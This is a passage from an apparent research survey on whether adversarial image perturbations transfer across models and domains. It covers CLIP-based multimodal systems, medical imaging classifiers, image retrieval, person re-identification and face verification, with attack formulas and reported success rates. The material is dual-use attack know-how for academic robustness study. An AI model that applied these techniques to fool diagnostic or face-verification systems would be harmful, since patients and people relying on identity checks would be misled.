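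The victim's weights are the same in every row, and only the pictures and class names change, so what Huang and colleagues call transfer across domains is a weaker test than attacking separate networks trained on birds or cars. The main results also lack a noise baseline, which makes the very high figures for CIFAR's tiny images hard to interpret. AdvCLIP, an earlier pattern, lowered accuracy by only about 3% on average, which suggests that these models withstand some disturbances well.

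GD-UAP patterns also transferred across tasks. A pattern made on a segmentation network with a ResNet-152 backbone lowered CLIP's accuracy by 34.6%, not far below the 40.7% drop from the pattern made on a ResNet-152 classifier.

Huang and colleagues also tested four systems that combine a CLIP image encoder with a language model. The table gives the relative loss in score with the pool of 64. The captioning score compares the generated captions with human ones.

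| System | Captions, COCO | Questions, OK-VQA | Questions, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The pattern did far less damage to MiniGPT-4 than to BLIP-2, although both use the same image encoder, so the damage depends on more than the encoder. The two systems have different language models and take images of different sizes, and the attack has to stretch the pattern to fit.

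The attacker's choice of images mattered little, as replacing ImageNet with COCO lowered the 16-encoder average only from 69.2% to 65.4%. The encoders contribute far more, since many learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web images. Four of the nine victims were trained on the same web collections as some encoders in the largest pool. This overlap does not account for most of the effect, because only two victims shared a collection with encoders in the pool of 16.

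### Attacks without a trained classifier

In a no-box attack, the attacker has no pretrained network either. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) replaces it with small auto-encoders that the attacker trains from scratch. An auto-encoder compresses a picture into a short code and learns to produce a picture from that code, so it can learn without a large labelled collection. Li, Guo and Chen report that as few as 20 images from two classes were enough for their auto-encoders to learn features useful for distinguishing images.

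A surrogate network trained on twenty images cannot learn what ImageNet's 1,000 categories look like. If its perturbations transfer, they probably exploit responses to edges and textures that most vision networks share. Li, Guo and Chen also found that their altered images differ intrinsically from those made with ordinary surrogates. The attacker still needs a handful of relevant images.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) dispenses with training as well. It sets two conditions for a practical attack: it should use neither a surrogate nor queries to the victim, and it should not depend on the victim's training data. The method splits pictures into coarse content, such as gradual changes in brightness, and fine detail. It keeps the coarse content of the original picture, adds the fine detail of an adversarial patch made without training,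 and clips the result to the budget:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(\mathrm{low}(x)+\mathrm{high}(p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the patch. Suppose a pixel value is 120 and the coarse content at that point is 112, so that the picture's own detail adds 8. If the patch's detail there is −15, the sum is 97, and clipping with a budget of 10 raises it to 110. The attack thus removes some of the picture's own texture and puts a foreign one in its place.

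The 2022 paper calls the results competitive with mainstream transfer attacks. That is a modest standard for some victim models, since gradient attacks on a single surrogate often transfer poorly. Still, the idea is plausible, because Nakka and Alahi found that LTP, the earlier attack by Nakka and Salzmann, covered every picture in similar circular textures. If one repeated texture causes most of the errors, an attacker may not need a network to find it. The attacker may need only general knowledge about image classifiers, in particular that many of them rely heavily on fine detail.

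## Do natural-image perturbations fool medical imaging models?

Universal perturbations computed from ordinary photographs changed the output of skin, retina and chest X-ray classifiers on roughly 30% to 80% of images, but in those tests the attacker had the classifiers' weights. When the attacker has to use a surrogate model, success depends heavily on whether both networks started from ImageNet weights. There is very little evidence on whether attacks transfer from natural-image surrogates to medical models that were never trained on natural images.

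### What is different about medical images

Chest X-rays and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina's layers) are greyscale, so networks built for colour photographs receive three copies of the same channel. Tissue slides are in colour, but the stains limit them to a narrow range, mostly pinks and purples. Clinics also take images with fixed positioning and exposure, so two chest X-rays resemble each other far more than two everyday photographs do. Medical tasks often have few classes, sometimes just "disease" and "no disease".

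Labelled medical images are also scarce, so developers usually start with a network trained on ImageNet and continue training it on medical images (fine-tuning), which takes less time and often improves accuracy. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) observed that nearly all of the most successful published methods fine-tuned one of a few ImageNet networks. They warned that this lack of variety could make transferable attacks easier to build.

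### Tiny perturbations suffice when the attacker has the weights

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-50 networks to sort eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin images into two classes. They attacked each network using its own gradients. At a perturbation budget of only 1, PGD lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on eye photographs, from 94.0% to 0% on X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin images.

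They concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which they say often need a budget above 8. That figure is for targeted attacks, but their own attacks were untargeted, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Their main explanation is that networks designed for ImageNet are too complex for simple medical tasks, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image. But their chest X-ray networks became more vulnerable as the number of classes grew from two to four. If more classes make the task harder, this explanation implies that the networks should have become less vulnerable.

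These results do not show whether a perturbation works when the attacker cannot access the network's gradients. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that transferred perturbations became visible before they did severe damage, and suggested that medical systems may not be very easy to attack in that setting.

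### Patterns computed from photographs

*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) tests an attacker who has the target model's weights but no medical images. It reuses the fine-tuned classifiers from *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021), which computed universal perturbations from medical images. The skin classifier had seven classes and 7,000 training images, the OCT classifier four classes and 7,840 images, and the chest X-ray classifier two classes and 1,800 images.

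The new attack went once through 100,000 ImageNet photographs and adjusted a single pattern with gradient steps on the victim. The algorithm can run without medical data because the victim gives every photograph some diagnosis. The budget was a share $\zeta$ of the average size of the medical images:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \zeta\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i\|_p$$

For skin images and X-rays, $p=2$, which limits the pattern's Euclidean length. If the pixel values have a root-mean-square size of 150, for example, a share of 4% allows changes with a root-mean-square size of 6. For OCT scans, $p=\infty$, which limits the largest change to any pixel. If the brightest pixels are near 255, a share of 8% would allow changes of up to about 20.

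At a relative magnitude of 4%, the patterns changed about 80% of Inception-v3's predictions on skin images, about 70% of ResNet-50's and 30% to 50% of VGG-16's. At 8%, they changed 40% to 70% of predictions on OCT scans. Random patterns of the same size changed far fewer predictions, and patterns computed from medical images changed more. Patterns computed from Open Images photographs worked about as well as those from ImageNet in most cases.

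On chest X-rays, the fooling rate levelled off at about 50% for all three architectures. The perturbation made the networks label most images as normal. Half the test images were normal, so a fooling rate near 50% means that the networks missed most cases of pneumonia. The photographs used to compute the perturbation probably caused this bias. The chest networks labelled about 80% of them as pneumonia, so the algorithm could change the most labels by pushing them all towards "normal".

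Minagi and colleagues also computed patterns meant to make models assign images to a chosen class. Each cell in the table gives the share of images assigned to that class with the ImageNet pattern, followed by the share with a random pattern of the same size. The size limit was 8% for OCT scans and 4% for the others.

| Images | Chosen class | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
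| Skin | Melanoma | 97.1 / 14.5% | 96.0 / 11.8% | 10.5 / 8.8% |
| Skin | Ordinary mole | 98.8 / 64.1% | 96.2 / 70.2% | 86.6 / 73.3% |
| OCT | Abnormal blood vessels | 99.2 / 26.5% | 35.5 / 26.1% | 98.3 / 25.4% |
| OCT | Normal | 98.2 / 27.6% | 99.7 / 29.3% | 92.3 / 26.5% |
| Chest X-ray | Pneumonia | 60.0 / 45.0% | 75.3 / 46.1% | 72.3 / 44.1% |
| Chest X-ray | Normal | 97.6 / 55.7% | 100 / 54.4% | 95.7 / 54.8% |

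A high success rate can mean little here. The 86.6% rate for ordinary moles on VGG-16 is only 13 points above the rate for random patterns, because most images in that dataset show ordinary moles. Patterns computed from medical images reached at least 97% in every test, so those computed from photographs were an unreliable substitute in a few tests and a nearly perfect one in most.

This is an easy form of data-only cross-domain transfer because the surrogate and the victim are the same network. Minagi and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly have the victim network, since developers sometimes publish medical networks as open-source projects or share them between hospitals instead of sharing patient data.

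### How ImageNet weights affect transfer between medical models

Finlayson and colleagues also trained two ResNet-50 networks separately for each task, both fine-tuned from ImageNet, and attacked one with PGD perturbations made on the other, the surrogate. The attack lowered the victim's accuracy from 91.0% to 0.01% on eye photographs, from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on skin images. Because the two networks shared an architecture and pretraining, the experiment could not show how much each of these similarities contributed to the transfer.

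Bortsova and colleagues varied these factors one at a time. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 14 types of findings in chest X-rays, and breast cancer spread in stained lymph node tissue. They split each training set into two halves with no patients in common.

Their measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. An AUC of 0 means the network scores every healthy image above every diseased one.

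The first table shows how transfer depends on the perturbation budget, converted here from a −1 to 1 scale to the 0–255 scale. The attack is PGD, and all networks were trained from random weights on the same half of the data.

| Images | Unaltered | Budget 1.3 | Budget 2.6 | Budget 5.1 | Budget 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
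| Lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the values of each perturbation across the image. Shuffled PGD perturbations never lowered the AUC by more than 0.02, so nearly all the damage came from the original spatial pattern. The one exception among the attacks they tested was the single-step method on eye photographs, where shuffled perturbations with a budget of 7.7 lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.73.

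They used a budget of 2.6 for the remaining experiments because larger perturbations were no longer subtle. At 2.6, a careful viewer could still see the change on X-rays, but it was almost invisible on the other two kinds of image. The next table gives the victim's AUC, averaged over PGD and the single-step attack. The surrogate and victim were trained on the same images.

| Victim's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Architectures | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
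|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | no attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random | same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | same | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | Random | same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | Random | different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
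| Random | ImageNet | different | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Random | different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The attack was much stronger on eye photographs and X-rays when both networks were pretrained on ImageNet than when neither was. With pretraining, the eye network's AUC fell to 0.00 when the two networks shared an architecture and to 0.24 when they did not. Without pretraining, it fell to 0.44 and 0.55, respectively. On tissue images, pretraining made transfer weaker.

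Bortsova and colleagues link the effect of pretraining on transfer to how much pretraining improves the network. ImageNet weights raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for eye photographs and 0.03 for X-rays, but did not raise it for tissue. The effect on transfer followed the same order. A network that benefits more from ImageNet presumably keeps more of what it learned there. Three datasets are few for such a correlation, but the results for different architectures support part of the argument. Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 cannot share starting weights, so their similarity must lie in what they learned from ImageNet.

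For eye photographs, a mismatch in either direction weakened the attack considerably. Finlayson and colleagues therefore tested nearly the most favourable case for an attacker. Their near-total success on eye photographs agrees with the 0.00 in the table, but it would probably not carry over to a victim model with different starting weights.

All of these surrogates were trained on the victim's medical task, so the table does not show what an attacker can do with an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

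### Segmentation and newer models

The clearest success with a surrogate trained on natural images comes from Xia and colleagues, who used the public SAM encoder to reduce a CT organ-segmentation model's overlap score to nearly zero. They motivate the attack partly by medical privacy, which keeps attackers from obtaining the data needed to train a closer surrogate. Privacy gives little protection when developers have built the victim model on the public encoder.

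Pathology now also has foundation models, large networks trained on many unlabelled tissue slides, whose output serves as input for smaller classifiers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed a single universal pattern on one such model, UNI2-h, with a budget of 20. The pattern lowers the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for the original and altered images. Random masking and dropping some attention connections during optimisation keep the pattern from fitting UNI2-h too closely. Without these steps, it degraded UNI2-h more and other models less.

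In the study's preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), the pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on nine kinds of colon tissue to 12.3%. It lowered Prov-GigaPath's accuracy from 96.4% to 48.7% and Virchow2's from 97.2% to 25.5%, although the attack used neither model. In the 2026 version, the same pattern reduced accuracy on another tissue collection, LC25000, from 92.8% to 46.9% for KimiaNet and from 83.1% to 20.0% for CSCO, both convolutional pathology networks. It worked less well on smooth muscle because the tissue's even texture gives fine noise little to disrupt.

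The surrogate was a pathology model, so this is transfer within one medical field. The perturbation budget is about eight times the one Bortsova and colleagues considered subtle, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but report clearly visible changes on one of the other datasets they tested.

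*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports that perturbations transferred between networks on four medical datasets with average success rates of about 81% to 92%. These rates are not evidence about working medical classifiers, because the seven target networks were trained on ImageNet and never fine-tuned on medical images. Success meant that the network misclassified the altered image, and a network that has not learned the diagnoses would misclassify most images without any attack. This would also explain why the success rate for the transformer networks had almost no correlation (0.01) with the size of the perturbation, even though budgets ranged from 2 to 32.

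The 2025 attack *LatAtk* concentrates its perturbation on lesions and is designed for high transferability. Its developers leave tests on unfamiliar kinds of medical image, such as newer forms of MRI, to future work.

### Victims trained from scratch on medical images

Minagi and colleagues repeated their attack on Inception-v3 networks trained from random weights on medical images alone. They doubled the perturbation budget, to 16% for OCT scans and 8% for the other images. The table gives the fooling rates.

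| Source of the pattern | Skin | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| Random pattern | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

On skin images and X-rays, the photographs worked much less well than they had on fine-tuned networks, despite the larger budget. On OCT scans they worked as well as medical images, so avoiding ImageNet weights did not remove the weakness. Avoiding those weights also lowered accuracy on skin images from 87.7% to 79.2%. The attacker still had the victim's weights in all of these tests.

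An attacker without the victim model's weights needs a surrogate model. For victims trained from scratch, Bortsova and colleagues tested only surrogates trained on medical images. The attack was weaker when the surrogate was trained on the other half of the data instead of the victim's own training images. When both models had the same architecture, the victim's AUC was 0.56 instead of 0.44 on eye photographs, 0.56 instead of 0.48 on X-rays and 0.67 instead of 0.41 on tissue. Both halves came from the same collection, so training the surrogate on images from another hospital would probably weaken the attack further.

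Attacks had the least effect on networks trained from scratch on few images. Bortsova and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained target networks from scratch on a tenth of one half (about 4,000 eye photographs or X-rays, or 15,000 tissue patches), and attacked them with surrogates trained from scratch on the other half. The targets' AUC fell by at most 0.03. The eye and X-ray networks were poor to begin with, at 0.61 and 0.64, but the tissue network fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. An eye network trained on the same few images but starting from ImageNet weights had a higher AUC, 0.88, which fell to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture and also started from ImageNet weights.

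These results suggest that an ordinary ImageNet classifier would be a weak surrogate against a medical network trained from scratch. Surrogates pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the victim's task and images reduced such networks' AUC to between 0.60 and 0.71, and a surrogate without that medical training would probably reduce it less. In the opposite direction, generators trained against a chest X-ray network had a limited advantage over noise.

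The estimate is uncertain because Bortsova and colleagues used a small perturbation budget and attacked the surrogate's output. Attacks on the middle layers, with a budget of 10, transferred much better from ImageNet to classifiers of birds and cars, and they might also work better against medical models. Neither Bortsova and colleagues nor Minagi and colleagues tried such an attack on a medical network trained from scratch.

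## Do perturbations transfer to retrieval, person re-identification and face recognition?

Perturbations transfer well between some face recognition models, even those trained on images of different people, but poorly between image search systems with different backbones. Results for person re-identification, the task of finding the same pedestrian in images from other cameras, fall in between.

All three kinds of system turn an image into an embedding, a vector of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers, and compare images by the distance between their embeddings. Training moves the embeddings of pictures of the same person or building closer together and those of other pictures further apart. Most people and places the system is used on were not in its training data, so it has no class for them. An attack therefore has to move the image's embedding away from its true matches or towards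 the embedding of some other image, instead of changing a predicted label.

### Moving an image in embedding space

Let $F(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, scaled to length 1. An untargeted attack takes an image $x_m$ that should match $x$ and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|F(x+\delta)-F(x_m)\big\|_2$$

A targeted attack minimises the distance to a chosen image $x_t$ instead. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so attacks that use cosine similarity have the same objective.

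In two dimensions, every embedding is a point on a circle, described by its angle. Suppose a system has stored a photo of Anna at 0° and one of Ben at 140°, and a new photo of Anna is at 20°. Two points separated by an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. The system declares a match when the distance is below 1.0, which means an angle below 60°. The table shows what happens as an attack turns the new photo's embedding towards Ben's.

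| Turn | New angle | Distance to Anna | Distance to Ben | Match | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20° | 0.35 | 1.73 | Anna | Anna |
| 45° | 65° | 1.07 | 1.22 | none | Anna |
| 55° | 75° | 1.22 | 1.07 | none | Ben |
| 65° | 85° | 1.35 | 0.92 | Ben | Ben |

A system with a threshold stops recognising Anna once a perturbation has turned her photo's embedding 40° towards Ben's, and it accepts the photo as Ben's after 60°. A search engine, which only ranks the stored photos, puts Ben first after 50°. The same perturbation can therefore succeed by one measure and fail by another.

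The victim model also has its own embedding space, so a perturbation that rotates the photo's embedding by 65° on the surrogate might rotate it by only 30° on the victim. The embedding would then be at a distance of 0.85 from that of Anna's stored photo, which still counts as a match.

### Image retrieval

Image search systems usually run a convolutional backbone and then pool its output, which reduces each channel's grid of activations to one number. Max pooling keeps the largest activation, while generalised-mean pooling averages all the activations with extra weight on the large ones. An attacker may not know the backbone, the pooling method or the size the system scales images to.

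Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, computed one universal pattern from 1,691 photographs. For their strongest loss, they grouped the reference images into clusters, took the reversed order of the clusters as the target, and adjusted the pattern to bring the whole ranking closer to it. They also rescaled the images at random during optimisation, because search systems accept images of many sizes. On two of the models, this increased the drop in score to 57% and 64%, compared with 17% to 30% for patterns optimised at a single size.

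The six models tested combine three backbones with the two kinds of pooling. The scores are mean average precision and the precision of the first ten results, on photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris. The table gives the average relative drop in score, with the two kinds of pooling averaged together.

| Surrogate's backbone | Victim is the surrogate | Same backbone, other pooling | AlexNet victims | VGG-16 victims | ResNet-101 victims |
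|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.6% | 36.6% | – | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| VGG-16 | 65.8% | 63.2% | 15.5% | – | 19.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 65.5% | 63.1% | 15.1% | 22.4% | – |

With VGG-16 and ResNet-101, the attack lost almost none of its effect when the attacker did not know the pooling method, but it lost about two thirds or more when the attacker did not know the backbone. All six models started from ImageNet weights and continued training on the same landmark collection, so the experiment varies the network but not the training data.

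Patterns made on untrained networks, a rough noise baseline, lowered the scores by 5.5% on the AlexNet model and 1.7% on the VGG-16 model, both with generalised-mean pooling. Patterns made on ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the victim's backbone lowered them by 33.0% and 28.9%. These cross-task patterns lowered the scores more than any pattern made on a retrieval model with a different backbone. As with detectors, sharing the victim's backbone mattered more than sharing its task.

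The attacker got even better results, 39.7% and 44.7%, by training a substitute model to reproduce the victim's rankings, but this is not pure transfer because it requires the victim's search results.

**Matching another image exactly.** Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, studied a targeted version of the problem with a privacy motive. Someone wants to search with a private picture without uploading it. The attack alters a harmless carrier image, such as a flower, until the network gives it the private picture's embedding. It minimises

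$$1-F(x)\cdot F(x_t)+\lambda\|x-x_c\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the private picture and $x_c$ the carrier. There is no fixed budget, and $\lambda$ was 0 in most experiments. The carrier stayed recognisable because the optimisation started from it and settled nearby.

Tolias and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the victim's convolutional layers but may not know the pooling, so they replaced the first term with one that matches the distribution of activations in each channel. A channel with activations 1, 1, 4 and 6 has a maximum of 6 and a mean of 3, wherever in the image the four values occur. An image that reproduces the private picture's values in every channel therefore gets the same embedding under any pooling that ignores position.

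The attack succeeds if the altered flower retrieves the same results as the private picture, so a large drop in score means it failed. With AlexNet on the Paris photographs, mean average precision fell by 4.4 points from 32.9 when the flower was optimised for generalised-mean pooling but the victim model summed the activations instead. When the flower was optimised with the distribution loss, it fell by 0.1 points.

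An unknown image size weakened the attack more. When a ResNet-18 victim shrank images to 512 pixels, a size the attack was not optimised for, the score fell from 49.7 to 29.0. Blurring the image during optimisation kept the score at 37.8, probably because methods of shrinking an image differ in how they treat fine detail.

The attack failed on a backbone it had not been optimised for. Tolias and colleagues optimised the flower image on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together, then searched with VGG-16. All three backbones were trained on ImageNet. The retrieval scores fell from 54.0 to 6.6 on the Paris photographs and from 85.7 to 13.1 on a set of holiday pictures, so the flower retrieved almost nothing relevant to the private picture. The researchers concluded that transfer to new backbones is much harder in retrieval than in classification.

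Two papers from 2025 also report weak transfer to newer retrieval models. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses CLIP with a transformer backbone as the surrogate and ALBEF, another model that matches pictures with captions, as a victim. On the Flickr30k photographs, the reported effect of five attacks on the top result was only 2.5% to 3.9% for searches by picture and 4.9% to 7.7% for searches by caption. The paper describes the degradation in its transfer tests as "relatively low".

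*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) studies attacks on systems that answer questions by first retrieving relevant pages as images. The attacker tries to create a single image that the system retrieves for every question. When the attacker had the CLIP model used for retrieval, the image came first for all questions. With two newer retrieval models, ColPali and GME, it never came first, even though the attacker had their weights. Attacks on models that the attacker could not inspect consistently failed. The image has to lie close to every question in the set, which is much harder than moving one picture away from its matches.

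### Person re-identification

Re-identification datasets consist of cropped pictures of pedestrians taken by several cameras. The people in the training set do not appear in the test set, and the main score is rank-1 accuracy.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, trained a perturbation generator with a loss that reverses the ranking. For an altered picture $x'$, it is

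$$\Big[\max_{\text{others}}\|F(x')-F(x_o)\|^2-\min_{\text{same}}\|F(x')-F(x_s)\|^2+\Delta\Big]_+$$

Here $x_o$ ranges over pictures of other people in the batch (non-matches), $x_s$ ranges over pictures of the same person (matches), and $\Delta$ is a margin. The brackets set negative values to zero. If the farthest non-match is at a squared distance of 1.9, the nearest match is at 0.1 and the margin is 0.3, the loss is $1.9 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.1$. The loss is zero only when the nearest match is farther away than the farthest non-match by at least the margin, so every match ranks behind every non-match.

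The generator also learns from a classification loss on the identities in the training set and from a term that preserves the image's appearance. The surrogate was AlignedReID, a re-identification model that compares body parts as well as whole images. Wang and colleagues trained it on Market1501, a dataset of 1,501 people, and used a perturbation budget of 16. The other victim models differ from it in design, training dataset or both.

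| Victim | Victim's dataset | What differs from the surrogate | Rank-1 before | Rank-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignedReID | Market1501 | Nothing | 91.8% | 1.4% |
| PCB | Market1501 | Model | 88.6% | 31.7% |
| HACNN | Market1501 | Model | 90.6% | 14.8% |
| LSRO | Market1501 | Model | 89.9% | 17.0% |
| AlignedReID | CUHK03 | Dataset | 61.5% | 4.9% |
| HACNN | CUHK03 | Both | 48.0% | 3.6% |
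| LSRO | DukeMTMC | Both | 72.0% | 19.4% |
| Mudeep | CUHK03 | Both | 32.1% | 19.4% |

When both the model and the dataset changed, HACNN scored 3.6% and LSRO scored 19.4%. The Mudeep result comes from a weaker attack that altered only about 4,000 pixels.

Wang and colleagues judged that attacks work almost as well across datasets as on the surrogate itself. That holds for victims trained on CUHK03, but when the attack was trained on CUHK03 and the victim on Market1501, rank-1 accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 34.3%. HACNN also lost more of its accuracy on CUHK03, where both the model and the dataset differed from the surrogate's, than on Market1501, where only the model differed. The CUHK03 victims are much less accurate to begin with, and are probably easier to disturb by any means.

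The transfer results have no noise baseline, and a separate test on AlignedReID suggests that they need one. That test used a budget of 40 and changed only some of the pixels. Uniform noise at random positions reduced rank-1 accuracy to 51.1%, and the trained attack reduced it to 39.7%. Noise with a budget of 16 would do less damage, so it is unlikely to explain the largest drops in the table. The budget also strongly affects the attack itself. Lowering it from 16 to 10 raised the remaining accuracy on the surrogate from 1.4% to 24.4%.

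In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each victim model searched images from the dataset it was trained on. Bian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification*, also tested victims trained on a different dataset from the one they searched, as happens when an operator installs a ready-made model. They call this cross-test transfer.

Their method rehearses transfer during training. In each round it draws one model and one dataset to update a copy of the generator, then measures how well the updated copy works on a different model and dataset. The errors from this second step train the original generator. Two additions widen the range of conditions:

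- The method deletes random patches of the perturbation, so that the generator cannot rely on the one body region that a particular surrogate favours. On a picture of 256 by 128 pixels, the patches would form a grid of 16 by 8.
- It mixes the activation statistics of several datasets inside the test model, to imitate victims trained elsewhere.

Bian and colleagues report that the method beats earlier attacks by 11.3% in mean relative loss of mAP when the model, dataset and victim's training domain all differ. When only the model and dataset differ, the reported gain is 20.0% in the abstract and 21.5% in the introduction.

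Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CLIP in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*. Attacks such as PDCL use CLIP's representation of a class name, but in re-identification every picture has the same class, "person". They therefore trained five small networks that turn a picture into made-up words for the upper clothing, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. The perturbation generator pushes each word away from its original value and towards the least similar one in the batch. They claim a 22.9% gain in mean drop rate over earlier attacks when both model and dataset change. As with PDCL, CLIP's training on web pictures gives the attacker broader knowledge than in the 2020 experiments.

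### Face recognition

A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing the distance between their embeddings with a threshold. Zhong and Deng (2020, *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*) set each victim model's threshold so that it would wrongly accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people. They used the 6,000 standard pairs of the LFW face collection, of which 3,000 show different people, so each threshold depends on only about three wrongly accepted pairs.

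The test paired 100 source photographs with 100 photographs of other people, giving 10,000 pairs that the models had rejected before the attack. The attack alters the source photograph within a budget of 10 and succeeds if the victim model then accepts the pair. As in other targeted tests, the missing noise baseline matters less here than it does for untargeted attacks.

Zhong and Deng compared two attack losses on four ResNet-50 models, each trained on a different face database. One loss uses identity labels, and the attack aims for the label of the person in the surrogate's training set who is closest to the second photograph, according to the surrogate. The other loss is the distance between the two photographs' embeddings. Averaged over the 12 pairs of different models, iterative attacks succeeded on 11.2% of photograph pairs with the label loss and 27.8% with the embedding distance.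 Labels fit poorly because the people photographed may not be in the surrogate's training set, while the distance can be computed for any face.

They then strengthened the distance attack with momentum and random transformations of the image at each step. Their own addition, DFANet, randomly sets some of the surrogate's convolutional activations to zero at every step (10% for ResNet-50), so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of the surrogate. Each row of the table is an average over 12 pairs of models.

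| What differs between the models | Plain distance attack | With momentum and transformations | With DFANet as well | Lowest pair with DFANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training database | 27.8% | 78.7% | 88.3% | 64.0% |
| Training loss | 24.2% | 85.6% | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Architecture | 18.9% | 81.9% | 88.5% | 64.8% |

Changing the training database reduced transfer no more than changing the architecture did, but the databases probably share some people because face collections draw heavily on celebrities. The photographs to be imitated came from VGGFace2, one of the four training databases. The model trained on VGGFace2 was the best surrogate for the plain attack, with success rates of 32% to 66%. Training on those faces may have improved its results.

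The acceptance threshold also affects these rates. In a test on one commercial service, tightening the threshold from one false acceptance in 1,000 to one in 100,000 lowered DFANet's success from 83.8% to 56.7% when the surrogates were trained on the smallest database. Rates measured at one in 1,000 would therefore overstate the risk to a system with a stricter threshold.

Zhong and Deng also compared DFANet with the universal patterns of GD-UAP in untargeted attacks, and DFANet lowered the victim models' verification performance more. They excluded pairs in which both photographs were perturbed, because a universal pattern can make two altered images similar to each other. The shared pattern shifts both embeddings in a common direction, so photographs of two different people may end up closer together. Measuring only changed labels would miss this effect.

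*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) still finds a large gap between success on the model the attacker can inspect and success on others, both for PGD at every budget tested and for the paper's own attack. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) tests smaller budgets of 4 and 8 and groups victim models by whether they share the surrogate's backbone or training loss. Its attack outperforms two older ones on models the attacker cannot inspect, while success on the surrogates stays at 100%.

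### Which of the three transfers least?

Image search has the weakest published transfer across backbones, especially for targeted attacks. Part of the gap between image search and face recognition comes from how they are tested. A face attack only needs to bring one photograph within a threshold of another, whereas the altered flower image had to reproduce a list of results.

The attacks also differ in strength. Without enhancements, the distance attack on faces succeeded on only 18.9% of pairs across architectures, and momentum and random transformations raised this to 81.9%. Neither retrieval study used both enhancements while optimising a separate perturbation for each image. Li and colleagues used momentum and random resizing but applied one perturbation to every image. Tolias and colleagues optimised each image separately, without random transformations.

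The images probably matter too. Face models receive tightly cropped faces in nearly the same position, and they all learn to separate people by similar features. Re-identification models receive cropped pedestrians, which vary more in pose and viewpoint, and search engines handle any subject at many sizes. Two separately trained networks are likely to have more in common when their images are more uniform. No experiment here applies the same attack, with the same budget, to all three kinds of system, so none tests this directly.

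## Do image perturbations carry over to video models?

Perturbations computed frame by frame on ordinary ImageNet classifiers fooled action-recognition networks on about 78% of test videos from one dataset and 66% from another. The attacks altered every frame, with a perturbation budget of 16, and all the victim models were 3D versions of ResNet. There is less evidence for other designs, and the effect of compressing the altered video remains largely untested.

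### What changes between a picture and a clip

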